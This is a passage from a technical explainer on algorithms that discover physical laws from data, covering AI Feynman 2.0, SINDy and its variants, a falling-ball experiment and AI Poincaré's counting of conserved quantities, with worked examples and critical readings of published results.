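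**Probability distributions.** Some laws give probabilities, such as where an electron in a hydrogen atom is likely to be. The data are then samples, with no output column to fit. AI Feynman 2.0 first trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network g that maps the samples onto a standard bell curve. The estimated density at x is n(g(x))·|J|, where n is the bell curve's density and J measures how much g stretches space near x. The program then searches for a formula that fits these densities.

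The program recovered 8 of 10 distributions. In one failure, the true formula for an electron contained cos²θ, but the program selected cos(cos θ). Without a squaring operation, cos²θ has to be written as cos θ × cos θ, which takes five symbols, while cos(cos θ) takes three. After rescaling, the two differ by at most about 0.02, too little to distinguish them given the flow's errors.

Version 2.0 also recovered all 12 equations in a new set chosen for their modular structure, while the first version recovered five. It improved most in its tolerance of noise. For each noise level, this table shows how many of the 100 Feynman equations the program could recover at that level but no higher.

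| Highest noise level survived | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 21 | 2 |
| 10⁻³ | 35 | 10 |
| 10⁻² | 39 | 15 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0 | 73 |

Newton's law moved from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

### The network as an interpolator

Both versions of AI Feynman use a neural network to fill the gaps between data points, and query it for outputs or gradients. Neither examines how the network computes them. Calculating a gradient uses the network's weights, but two networks with identical outputs everywhere have identical gradients, even if they work differently inside. Any other sufficiently accurate and smooth interpolator could replace the network.

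Udrescu and Tegmark write that they do not care if the network generalises poorly outside the range of the data, and version 2.0 avoids using it there. Version 2.0 also ranks its final formulas on held-out data, not on the network's outputs. So when AI Feynman returns Newton's law, it has found a formula for the data. The network's outputs must have been close enough to the law for the tests to work, but that is not evidence that the network itself subtracts coordinates or squares distances.

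### Harder versions of the test

The Feynman equations became a standard benchmark and are now part of SRBench. But *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) argues that the data are too simple to show whether a method could discover a law. In the original data, even the speed of light is a variable between 1 and 5, and *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) also calls the ranges unrealistic. Friction, F = μN, and the force on a charge, F = qE, become the same problem, because each multiplies two numbers from the same range. About a quarter of the problems have at least one such duplicate. No dataset contains an irrelevant variable, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can leave one out. Language models may also have memorised the equations.

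Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt the 120 datasets with fixed constants and realistic ranges, then made a second version of each with one to three irrelevant variables added. They counted a formula as correct even if it differed from the true one by a constant term or factor.

| Problems | AI Feynman | PySR | AI Feynman, irrelevant variables added | PySR, irrelevant variables added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
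| Easy (30) | 30% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Medium (40) | 2.5% | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| Hard (50) | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Wide ranges may be part of the reason, since they were what defeated the network on the gravitational-wave equation.

The noise results have not held up well either. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) lists AI Feynman among the methods that collapse at 10% noise, with an average R² below zero on the Feynman problems. This is hard to reconcile with the 73 successes at 10⁻¹. The noise definitions may explain the discrepancy, since Udrescu and colleagues describe their noise as having a standard deviation of 10⁻¹, not 10% of the output's typical size. Taken literally, that would be a mild test for equations with large outputs.

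The approach still has promise when the fitted network is more accurate. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, test for additive separability by checking whether ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero. They found that ordinary networks are usually too inaccurate for such tests, which leads to false splits and missed real ones. Their type of network has exact formulas for its derivatives, and its error on this kind of derivative was typically about 1,200 times smaller than that of a network trained the standard way. Given the variables' units and 4,000 data points per equation, their program recovered all 120 noise-free equations, which no earlier method had done. At 10% noise, it recovered between 54 and 62, depending on how it chose the final formula.

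### A test on the Moon's orbit

In all these tests, someone had already chosen the right variables. Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, started from a year of hourly positions of the Moon, supplied by NASA's Horizons system. The Moon moves faster when it is closer to Earth, so it runs ahead of and then behind an imaginary moon that circles at a steady speed. The Equation of the Centre gives the angle between the two:

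ν − M = 2e·sin M + smaller terms.

Here M is the angle the steady moon has covered since its closest point to Earth, ν is the same angle for the real Moon, and e is the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle.

The researchers did much of the work before the search began. They projected the positions onto a plane, divided the year into 14 orbital cycles and calculated ν − M for AI Feynman to fit. They then tried three setups. The table gives one formula from each, with the study's penalty for poor fit (lower is better).

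| Inputs | Functions favoured | Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | all | M/(M² + 2) − 0.22 | 23.04 |
| M | trigonometric | −0.4M | 26.02 |
| sin M, sin 2M, sin 3M | trigonometric | 0.1095·sin M | 25.83 |

Only the third setup produced the main term of the law. Its coefficient implies an eccentricity of about 0.0548, very close to the accepted 0.0549. But sin M was already among the inputs, so the program only had to select it and find its coefficient. Heeffer's objection to giving BACON the sines of angles applies here too. Shah and colleagues also calculated ν from Kepler's first two laws, which imply the Equation of the Centre, so part of the answer may have been built into the data.

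The program did not find the smaller terms. Shah and colleagues think this is because other effects on the Moon's motion, such as the Sun's gravity, are of similar size.

Even the main term was less accurate than the formula from the first setup, which had a lower penalty. By the study's complexity measure, 0.1095·sin M is much simpler, at 4.3 against 20.5, but partly because sin M counts as a single variable once someone has supplied it. An astronomer would also reject the first formula because it does not repeat from one orbit to the next, but the program had no rule requiring this.

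## SINDy: finding differential equations by sparse regression

In the last setup of the Moon study, AI Feynman only had to pick sin M from its inputs and find its coefficient. SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, works entirely by this kind of selection. The user lists terms that might appear in a differential equation, called the library, and a regression selects the few to keep. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz proposed the method in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) because genetic searches like Schmidt and Lipson's are slow on large systems. They assumed that most physical systems need only a few terms.

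### From measurements to a matrix equation

Suppose we record several variables at many moments. We put the values in a matrix X, with a row for each moment and a column for each variable. A second matrix of the same shape, Ẋ, holds the variables' rates of change. The library matrix Θ(X) also has a row for each moment, but its columns are the candidate terms, calculated from the data. With two variables and terms up to the second degree, each row contains 1, x, y, x², xy and y². SINDy then looks for a matrix of coefficients Ξ that satisfies

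Ẋ = Θ(X)Ξ.

Each column of Ξ holds the coefficients of one differential equation. If the column for x has −1 in the row for y and zeros elsewhere, the equation is dx/dt = −y. "Sparse" means most entries are zero.

This is much easier than searching over trees because the unknown coefficients only multiply the terms, so least squares can find their best values directly, even when the terms are curved functions such as x² or sin x. However, the user has to fix everything inside a term beforehand. SINDy can use sin(2x) if it is in the library, but it can't change the 2 to a 3 or divide one term by another.

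Least squares alone gives nearly every term a coefficient, because even a useless term can fit a little noise. Trying every subset of terms is also hopeless, since 56 candidates have about 72 quadrillion subsets. Brunton and colleagues instead used sequentially thresholded least squares:

1. Fit all the terms by least squares.
2. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller in size than a threshold λ.
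3. Refit the terms that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Here is a made-up example in which the true law is dx/dt = x − x³ and the measured rates contain small errors.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dx/dt | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | −1.875 | −6 |
| Measured dx/dt | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.935 | −6.075 |

With a library of 1, x, x² and x³ and a threshold of 0.1, one pass gives these coefficients.

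| Step | 1 | x | x² | x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | −1.02 |
| Delete small terms | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | −1.02 |
| Refit | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −1.01 |

Both remaining coefficients are well above 0.1 in magnitude, so the algorithm stops at dx/dt = 0.99x − 1.01x³. Refitting improved the coefficients because the two deleted terms had been accounting for part of the effect of x.

The result depends on the threshold. At λ = 0.95, the first pass would delete x. Refitting x³ alone gives a coefficient of −0.72, so the next pass would delete that too and leave no equation. Brunton and colleagues suggest testing several thresholds on held-out data and choosing the one at the "elbow", which is the same idea as Schmidt and Lipson's cliff.

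Units also affect which terms the algorithm deletes. Delahunt and Kutz (2021), in *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes*, point out that if x stays near 10, then x² is near 100 and needs only a tenth of the coefficient to have the same effect as x. The algorithm therefore tends to delete x² first, so Delahunt and Kutz rescale the coefficients before comparing them.

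### The Lorenz system and the wake of a cylinder

Brunton and colleagues' best-known test used the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection whose motion is chaotic:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The data came from a simulation of the Lorenz system over 100 time units in steps of 0.001. The library held every product of x, y and z up to the fifth degree, which makes 56 terms and 168 possible coefficients for the three equations. SINDy correctly identified the seven coefficients that should be nonzero, with values within 0.03% of the true ones. For example, 28x came out as 27.998x.

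SINDy still chose the right terms under strong noise, but the noise was only in the rates of change, and x, y and z were exact. Real measurements usually have errors in the variables themselves, and the rates then have to be calculated from these noisy values. The test also shows why a good equation may predict a chaotic system badly. A tiny error in a coefficient soon puts the predicted path far from the true one, although both keep the same overall shape.

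A harder test used a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds a regular train of vortices. Each snapshot contained 292,500 numbers, far too many for a library. Brunton and colleagues reduced them to three: x and y, the strengths of the two most energetic flow patterns, and z, which tracks a shift in the average flow as the vortices develop.

This flow had puzzled researchers for about 15 years because the equations of fluid motion contain only quadratic nonlinear terms, but the vortices start up as if the system had cubic ones. This happens because z quickly settles close to x² + y², which turns a quadratic term such as xz into the cubic x³ + xy².

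SINDy returned equations with no terms above quadratic order, consistent with this explanation. But people had already done much of the discovery by choosing the three variables, and z came from the theory that had solved the puzzle. The equations also contained terms that the theory lacks, such as a constant of −0.12 in dx/dt. When Brunton and colleagues left out the data from before the flow settled, SINDy wrongly returned cubic terms in x and y.

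### Data that fit more than one equation

A simpler case shows what went wrong. Suppose a point moves around the circle x² + y² = 1 while a third variable w grows at a steady rate, dw/dt = 1. If the library contains 1, x² and y², then in every row of the data the entries for x² and y² add up to the entry for 1. These equations therefore fit equally well:

dw/dt = 1
dw/dt = x² + y²
dw/dt = 2/3 + x²/3 + y²/3.

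More measurements on the circle won't help, and neither will removing all the noise. But the equations give different rates elsewhere, such as 1, 4 and 2 at a distance of 2 from the centre.

A preference for short equations would favour the first, but the thresholding algorithm may not find it. If the least-squares program breaks ties by choosing the smallest coefficients, it returns the third. A threshold of 0.1 keeps all the terms of that equation, while a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the constant, which the refit changes to 1.

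The motion of the point itself is just as ambiguous. On the circle, these two systems are identical:

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

dx/dt = −y + x(1 − x² − y²), dy/dt = x + y(1 − x² − y²).

In the first, a point that starts at distance 2 stays at that distance, but in the second it spirals in to the circle. Telling them apart requires data from a trajectory that starts away from the circle. The same problem arises for a single trajectory of any system with a conserved quantity that the library can express, because that quantity has the same value in every row.

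When the data are noisy, nearly dependent columns are enough to cause the same problem. Delahunt and Kutz found that on typical Lorenz trajectories, a combination of x and y matches xz with an R² of about 0.97. They ran an improved version of SINDy on three trajectories at each of several noise levels, measured as a percentage of the signal's standard deviation. The table shows the equation it found for dx/dt from the first trajectory. The true equation is dx/dt = −10x + 10y.

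| Noise | Equation returned | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10.13x + 10.16y | unchanged |
| 100% | 5.88y − 0.18xz | −6.9x + 7.55y |
| 200% | −5.28x + 5.85y | unchanged |
| 300% | 3.5x + 4.38y − 0.34xz | −7.7x + 6.09y |

The last column replaces xz with the combination of x and y that it resembles. Delahunt and Kutz argue that this judges a method more fairly, since an equation that looks wrong may behave almost like the right one. But the conversion requires knowing the true terms, so it can't help with an unknown system. It is also approximate and holds only in the region that the trajectories visit. Their claim to find the correct terms at 300% noise depends on the conversion, and even the converted equations at that noise level produced simple figure-of-eight paths instead of the Lorenz system's irregular ones.

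### Noisy derivatives

Most instruments record positions or concentrations, not their rates of change. The simplest way to estimate a rate is to divide the difference between two readings by the time between them, but this magnifies errors in the readings. With the Lorenz test's time step of 0.001, an error of 0.01 in one reading puts the rate off by 10. Smoothing the data first helps, but it also flattens real peaks, which makes the coefficients too small.

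The weak form, or integral form, of SINDy avoids differentiating the data. We multiply both sides of the equation by a smooth function φ(t) that is zero at the start and end of some time interval, and then integrate. Integration by parts moves the derivative from x to φ:

−∫ φ′(t)·x(t) dt = ξ₁∫ φ(t)·θ₁(x(t)) dt + ξ₂∫ φ(t)·θ₂(x(t)) dt + …

Here θ₁, θ₂, … are the library terms, and ξ₁, ξ₂, … are their coefficients. We chose φ, so we know φ′ exactly. Each φ gives one equation for the coefficients, and many different φ give a regression like the original. The integrals also average over many readings, so much of the noise cancels.

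*Weak SINDy* (Messenger and Bortz, 2020) reports that this improves on standard SINDy "by orders of magnitude". *Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations* (2020) extends the method to equations that involve space as well as time, and reports success in many well-known cases with noise almost as strong as the signal. Users still have to choose φ, whose width and sharpness strongly affect the results (*Fourier Weak SINDy*, 2026).

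The weak form still has slightly wrong values for its nonlinear terms, because averaging does not remove every error. For example, if readings of x have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors in x average out to zero, but the squared readings are too large by 0.25 on average.

### Unstable selection

Noise can also change which terms survive. Because deletion is permanent, one unlucky fit can eliminate a true term. Ensemble methods reduce this risk by fitting many models to random samples of the data and combining them. Delahunt and Kutz, for example, take the median of each coefficient over about 15 samples before deleting any terms. They also restore a term if the equation's predictions get much worse without it.

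*Ensemble-SINDy* (2021) reports that fitting an ensemble of models lets SINDy work with less data and more noise. Disagreement among the models also shows where new measurements would be most informative.

A Bayesian version assigns each term a probability of belonging in the equation. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz, 2021) uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, where each coefficient is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a broad bell curve (the slab). The method fits the measured trajectory and needs no derivatives. It randomly samples many possible equations, favouring those that fit, and counts how often each term appears.

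They tested it on 50 noisy readings from a predator-prey model. In rescaled units, the true equation for the prey was du/dt = u − 0.68uv, where u is the number of prey and v the number of predators. Standard SINDy returned 0.62 + 0.54u − 0.49v − 0.32uv, which includes two false terms. The Bayesian method returned 1.06u − 0.73uv. It gave all four true terms in the two equations a probability of 1.00 and no false term more than 0.36.

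A second test, on an oscillator, gave a less clear result. The method assigned a probability of 0.50 to u³, which belonged in one of the equations, and 0.70 to u²v, which did not. Versions with and without u³ predicted the motion about equally well. The ambiguity disappeared when Hirsh and colleagues kept the same data but added the information that two of the true coefficients were around 0.1.

### Missing terms and unmeasured variables

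If the library lacks a term in the true equation, SINDy approximates it with the terms available. A pendulum follows d²x/dt² = −sin x in suitable units. Given only powers of x and data from moderate swings, SINDy would return something close to −x + x³/6. When the pendulum is balanced upside down, at x = π, the true acceleration is zero, but this formula gives about 2.

A very large library is also risky. Brunton and colleagues recovered a simple three-variable linear system with a library of terms up to the second or third degree, but adding terms of the fourth or fifth degree made the answer ambiguous, because the variables decayed exponentially and powers of one exponential can match another. They suggest starting with a small library and adding higher powers gradually.

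An unmeasured variable causes a different problem. The position x of a mass on a spring is only part of its state, so if we record nothing else, no function of x can give dx/dt. One remedy is to include earlier readings, known as delay coordinates. For the spring, the position a quarter of a period earlier is enough, because

dx/dt = −ω·x(t − T/4),

where T is the period and ω = 2π/T. This equation is exact, but it contains neither a velocity nor a force. Someone who didn't know about springs might read it as a system with a memory.

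### Learning the variables as well

Measurements sometimes contain all the necessary information but in an inconvenient form. A video of a pendulum shows its angle, for example, but no short equation relates the brightness of one pixel to that of the others. To handle such data, *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) combines SINDy with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them.

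The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the measurements **x** into a short list of coordinates **z**. The second half, the decoder, turns **z** back into **x**. The user chooses how many coordinates there are and which terms the library contains. Training adjusts the network and the SINDy coefficients together to reduce the sum of four penalties, each with its own weight:

- the error in rebuilding **x**
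- the error in d**z**/dt as predicted by the SINDy equation
- the error in d**x**/dt when the decoder converts that prediction back
- the total size of the SINDy coefficients.

The true d**z**/dt is computed from the measured d**x**/dt and the encoder's gradient using the chain rule. Every 500 passes through the data, the program permanently deletes terms whose coefficients are below 0.1 in magnitude. A final stage refits the remaining terms without the penalty on coefficient size.

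In one test, Champion and colleagues hid the Lorenz system in measurements with 128 numbers each, made by mixing the three variables and their cubes. The method returned

dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂
dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃
dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂.

Like the Lorenz equations, these have seven terms, but the second equation has no z₁ term and the third has an extra constant. The terms differ because the encoder can use any coordinates from which the decoder can rebuild the data, and changing coordinates changes the equation. In the earlier example dx/dt = x − x³, if we measure x from a different origin, so that x = z + 1, the equation becomes dz/dt = −2z − 3z² − z³, which has a z² term that the original lacked.

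Champion and colleagues undid the change by flipping and rescaling z₂ and by shifting and rescaling z₃. This gave

dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂
dz₂/dt = 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃
dz₃/dt = −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂.

Measuring all three variables in smaller units would turn both 5.5s into 1s, so this is very nearly the Lorenz system. But the researchers knew which equations they were looking for, and with an unknown system nobody could say which of the equivalent forms was the "expected" one.

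The method also produced different equations when trained from different random starting weights. Of ten runs on the Lorenz data, two produced models with seven terms, two with ten, one with eleven and five with at least fifteen. The ten-term models had the lowest errors, but Champion and colleagues highlighted a seven-term model because it was simpler. On the pendulum video, with a sine in the library, five of ten runs recovered d²z/dt² = −sin z.

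The results for a spiral wave in a chemical-style reaction were more ambiguous. Three runs produced a linear oscillator and six produced a nonlinear one, with similar errors. All the data came from one starting condition, so this is probably the circle problem again. When a system only repeats one loop, an encoder has a lot of freedom to reshape it to fit either equation.

These equations describe coordinates inside a trained network, unlike AI Feynman's formulas. But the training rewarded the network for having coordinates with a short equation, so its success isn't evidence that a network trained only to predict would develop such coordinates.

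Champion and colleagues' method needs data with almost no noise. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) adds a stage that estimates the noise in each measurement. A separate network learns to step the system forwards and backwards in time, and training adjusts the noise estimates until the corrected measurements agree with the network's steps. The program then subtracts the estimated noise and passes the cleaned data to the autoencoder. Ding tested this on the Lorenz system.

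| Noise | Error in rebuilding the data | Error in d**z**/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 15% | 2.4% | 8.4% |

The recovered equations had the right seven terms, with coefficients close to the true ones after rescaling. Ding also gives a change of variables, but its constants come from the 2019 paper and don't lead to the equations printed beside it. More importantly, Ding did not run the original autoencoder on the same noisy data, so it is unclear how much the new stage helps.

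### Dropping balls from a bridge

Most of these tests used simulated data generated by a short, exact law. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) tried SINDy on data from real falling balls. According to the textbook law, gravity accelerates every object downwards at 9.8 m/s², and air resistance explains differences in how objects fall.

The data came from videos of balls dropped twice each from a bridge about 35 metres high in Vancouver, shot on a handheld iPad at 15 frames per second. De Silva and colleagues analysed ten of the balls, including a golf ball, basketballs and plastic whiffle balls with holes. They smoothed the heights, estimated the accelerations, and gave SINDy a library of powers and products of height and velocity up to the third degree.

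When they fitted each ball separately, most of the equations contained a false dependence on height, and two contained only a constant. They then required the equations for all the balls to have the same terms, but let the coefficients differ. The false terms disappeared, leaving a constant and a multiple of the velocity v. Some of the results follow, with upward as the positive direction.

| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
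|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Baseball | −8.51 + 0.14v | −7.56 + 0.14v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

The constant in each equation should be the acceleration due to gravity, which is the same for every ball, but its magnitude ranges from 6.71 to 9.81 m/s² across the 20 drops. Seven of the 20 equations also have the wrong sign on v, which would mean the air pulls a falling ball down. The two errors partly cancel. At 20 m/s, the blue basketball's first equation gives an acceleration of −6.71 − 3.00 = −9.71 m/s², which is close to the expected value for a ball with little drag. So the equation can fit the fast part of the fall well while dividing the acceleration wrongly between gravity and air.

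SINDy also got the form of the drag term wrong. For most of each fall, the balls were moving fast enough that drag should have grown roughly with v², but SINDy returned a term proportional to v. Noise was only part of the reason. De Silva and colleagues simulated balls with an added v² term whose coefficient was about 0.1, and SINDy missed it even in noise-free data because the threshold removed it. Lowering the threshold let in false terms too. A more realistic drag law, which changes form as the ball speeds up, involved fractions that were not in the library, and SINDy again returned a multiple of v.

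Over the range of the data, the mistake hardly affected the predictions. Equations with only a v term predicted a ball's height on its other drop about as well as those with both v and v². The predictions differed more clearly when de Silva and colleagues extended them to 15 seconds. For the golf ball, the prediction from an equation with many terms diverged to infinity after about seven seconds, although the equation had closely matched the recorded fall.

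Requiring the same terms for every ball worked better than fitting each ball alone, but it assumed part of the conclusion, that one kind of law governs them all. SINDy did not find the other part, a single value for gravity. De Silva and colleagues argue that finding such laws takes better experiments as well as better algorithms. To find the v² term, they suggest making drag stronger by using a denser fluid or a large, light ball. Galileo did the opposite by rolling balls down ramps, where they move slowly and the air matters less.

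## AI Poincaré: finding conserved quantities

Conserved quantities can make SINDy's equations ambiguous when the data come from a single trajectory. *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2021) showed how to count a system's conserved quantities from a recorded trajectory, without needing the system's equations or a formula for any of the quantities.

### Counting dimensions

If a state consists of N numbers, we can treat it as a point in N-dimensional space. A conserved quantity confines the trajectory to points where that quantity has its starting value. In three dimensions, for example, fixing x² + y² + z² leaves the surface of a sphere, and fixing z as well leaves a circle. Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension, so

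number of conserved quantities = N − dimension of the region the trajectory fills.

A mass on a spring has two state variables, position x and velocity v, so N = 2. In suitable units the energy is ½(x² + v²), and the trajectory is a circle, which is one-dimensional. The number of conserved quantities is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and that quantity is the energy.

If the mass can oscillate in two directions, x and y, its state has four numbers. If the two oscillations have the same frequency, all four numbers return to their starting values after one period, so the trajectory is a closed loop and there are 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. These are the energy of each oscillation and the angular momentum, xv_y − yv_x.

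Now suppose one frequency is √2 times the other. The motion never repeats exactly, and the two oscillations eventually come close to every combination of phases. Each combination has two numbers, one phase per oscillation, so the trajectory fills a two-dimensional surface shaped like that of a doughnut. That leaves 4 − 2 = 2 conserved quantities, the energies of the two oscillations.

The subtraction works only if the trajectory eventually comes close to every point that the conserved quantities allow, an assumption known as ergodicity. A system that loses energy and comes to rest violates this assumption.

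### From a trajectory to a count

A recording is a list of separate points, so the program must estimate the dimension of the region they came from. This estimate depends on the scale. A short piece of a circle looks like a line, but the whole circle extends in two directions, and at very small scales the points may show only measurement noise. AI Poincaré therefore repeats its estimate at many scales, in four steps.

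1. **Whitening.** The program shifts and rescales the data so that the points have an average of zero and vary equally in every direction. If they hardly vary at all in some direction, that combination of variables is already a conserved quantity. The program counts it and removes that direction.
2. **Walk.** It adds random noise of typical size L to a point on the trajectory.
3. **Pull.** A neural network moves the noisy point back towards the trajectory. Its training loss is the average of |P(**y**) − **x**|², where **x** is the original point, **y** is the noisy one and P(**y**) is the network's output.
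4. **Principal components.** The program repeats the walk and pull many times from one starting point, then finds the perpendicular directions in which the resulting points vary most. The share of the total variance in each direction is its explained ratio.

The network cannot undo the noise completely, because many points on the trajectory could have produced the same noisy point. Its best estimate is roughly the nearest point on the trajectory. This removes the noise perpendicular to the trajectory but keeps the noise along it.

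For the spring, whitening gives a circle of radius √2. With L = 0.1, an ideal network would leave the points spread by about 0.1 along the circle and, because the circle curves, about 0.005 across it. The explained ratios are about 99.75% and 0.25%. The program counts one conserved quantity for each ratio below 0.1/N, which is 5% here, so it counts one for the spring.

The explained-ratio diagram plots these ratios against L. When L is smaller than the noise in the data, the points spread equally in all directions and every ratio is close to 1/N. The same happens when L is around 1, because the points then come from all over the trajectory. Between these extremes, one ratio falls almost to zero for each conserved quantity. Noise raises the lower end of this middle range, and if the data are too noisy, the range disappears.

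Like AI Feynman, AI Poincaré uses only its network's outputs, so its count of conserved quantities describes the trajectory and doesn't show whether a network trained to predict motion uses a conserved quantity.

### Five test systems

Liu and Tegmark tested the method on five simulated systems, with trajectories of 1,000 to a million time steps. They then used AI Feynman to search for formulas.

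| System | N | Count | Formulas found | Formulas missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2 | 1 | energy | – |
| Planet and fixed sun | 4 | 3 | energy, angular momentum | direction of the orbit's long axis |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | energy for small swings | energy for large swings |
| Charged particle in a magnetic mirror | 4 | 1 | energy | – |
| Three bodies under gravity | 12 | 6 | angular momentum, position and velocity of the centre of mass (two numbers each) | energy |

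All five counts were correct. When Liu and Tegmark repeated the last steps from 100 random starting points per system, the count rounded to the right number every time. An ordinary principal component analysis of the whole trajectory found only the four centre-of-mass quantities that the whitening step can find.

The formula search found 10 of 13 formulas and missed the long ones, as such searches usually do. So the program can detect a conserved quantity without finding its formula.

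### When the count depends on the recording

The count of six conserved quantities for three bodies includes the position of their centre of mass, which is constant only if the centre of mass is at rest. The count would be lower for a drifting group of stars. In general, the count applies to a trajectory over a certain length of time, and Liu and Tegmark explored how it changes.

One test used a slightly altered form of gravity, with force proportional to 1/r^(2+ε). This makes the planet's elliptical orbit turn by an angle of about ε with each orbit. If ε is 0.01, the direction of the ellipse is nearly constant over a few orbits but not over a hundred, so the program detected the third conserved quantity in short recordings but not in long ones. Similarly, when two stars orbited each other closely and a third was far away, the pair's own energy and angular momentum were nearly constant at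 first, so the program counted two extra conserved quantities until the third star disturbed the pair.

For a double pendulum with both arms started at the same angle, the number of conserved quantities AI Poincaré found depended on that angle. Small swings gave a count of two, because the motion separates into two independent oscillations whose energies are each nearly constant. Most larger swings gave one, but at about 65° the count rose to three because the pendulum happened to follow a closed loop.

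Liu and Tegmark present these results as discoveries, and they are useful because the program found a periodic orbit without being told to look for one. But a closed loop always gives a count of N − 1, whatever laws the system obeys, so a count of three from one trajectory could come from three conservation laws, a recording that is too short, or one unusual orbit. Recording more trajectories would help separate these cases.

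### Version 2.0: starting from the equations

Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, avoided the problem of unrepresentative trajectories by assuming that the differential equations are already known. If the equations are d**z**/dt = **f**(**z**), the chain rule gives the rate of change of any function H as

dH/dt = ∇H · **f**,

where ∇H is the gradient of H. H is therefore conserved if ∇H · **f** = 0 everywhere. Geometrically, **f** points along the trajectory and ∇H points in the direction in which H rises fastest, so H stays constant when the two are perpendicular. For the spring, **f** = (v, −x) and the energy has gradient (x, v), so the product is xv − vx = 0.

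The program represents H with a neural network and samples states from the whole region of interest, without needing to follow a trajectory. The loss is the average squared cosine of the angle between ∇H and **f**. Because the loss depends on the angle and not on the dot product itself, the network cannot lower it just by making H smaller.

To find several conserved quantities, the program trains as many networks as there are variables and adds a penalty when their gradients are parallel:

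loss = average cos²(∇Hᵢ, **f**) + λ · average cos²(∇Hᵢ, ∇Hⱼ).

If the weight λ is too large, training favours a false conservation law. Suppose a two-variable system has one conserved quantity and we train two networks. If both learn it, their gradients are parallel and the loss is λ. If one learns it and the other learns a function with a perpendicular gradient, which is not conserved, the loss is ½. The false law therefore has the lower loss when λ is above ½. Liu and colleagues saw this switch at about ½ in their experiments, and used λ = 0.02 elsewhere. With a weight this small, the networks may miss a real conserved quantity if they cannot fit it to within an error of roughly 0.02.

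**The rank test.** Some of the trained networks will still be redundant. If H is conserved, so is H², but H² adds no information. A set of functions is functionally independent if none of them can be calculated from the others. To test this, the program makes their gradients the columns of a matrix and finds its rank, the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. For the spring at x = 1, v = 2, the gradient of H is (1, 2) and the gradient of H² is (5, 10), which points in the same direction. The rank is 1, so there is one independent quantity. The program takes the highest rank over many sampled states because the gradients of independent functions can line up by coincidence at a few of them.

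A separate part of the program searches for formulas by brute force, as AI Feynman does. For each candidate formula H, it calculates ∇H and **f** at ten test points and rejects the candidate as soon as the cosine between them exceeds 0.0001 in absolute value. For example, the wrong candidate x² + 2v² for the spring gives a cosine of about −0.32 at x = 1, v = 1, so that one point is enough to reject it. Candidates that pass go through a full check, and the program keeps a formula only if it raises the rank. The search found 16 of the 21 conserved quantities that the paper lists for seven systems (a caption gives the total as 20), and it missed several because their formulas were too long.

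For an oscillator whose y frequency is twice its x frequency, the paper's first author expected only two conserved quantities, the x and y energies, since angular momentum is not conserved. The program correctly counted three. The third exists because the motion repeats after one cycle of x and two of y, so the trajectory is a closed loop.

The same reasoning gives three conserved quantities for a frequency ratio of 17:23, but the loop winds around so many times that it nearly fills a surface. The third quantity then changes very rapidly from one state to the next, and the networks' average conservation loss was about 13 times as high as for equal frequencies. For an irrational ratio, the third quantity is discontinuous everywhere. A physicist could not use it to predict anything, because the smallest measurement error would change its value completely.

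### Laws that hold only locally

These strange extra quantities are common. In *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026) start from a classical theorem that any smooth system with N variables has N − 1 independent conserved quantities near any state where it is not at rest. Near such a state, a smooth change of coordinates turns the trajectories into parallel lines. One coordinate measures progress along the lines, and the other N − 1 stay constant on each line.

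These local quantities may not extend to the whole space. In the system dx/dt = x, dy/dt = y, points move straight outwards from the origin. The ratio y/x is constant on each line, but all the lines meet at the origin, so the ratio can't have a single value there. Adriazola and colleagues trained networks on squares centred at (2, 0). The networks found a conserved quantity when the square stopped short of the origin, but the loss jumped when the square included it.

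Their method builds on neural deflation, which Zhu, Zhang and Kevrekidis (2023) introduced in *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation*. Neural deflation trains one network at a time. The version used here divides each new network's conservation loss by a measure of how far its gradient points away from the earlier networks' gradients. If the new network repeats a quantity already found, the divisor is zero and the loss becomes infinite.

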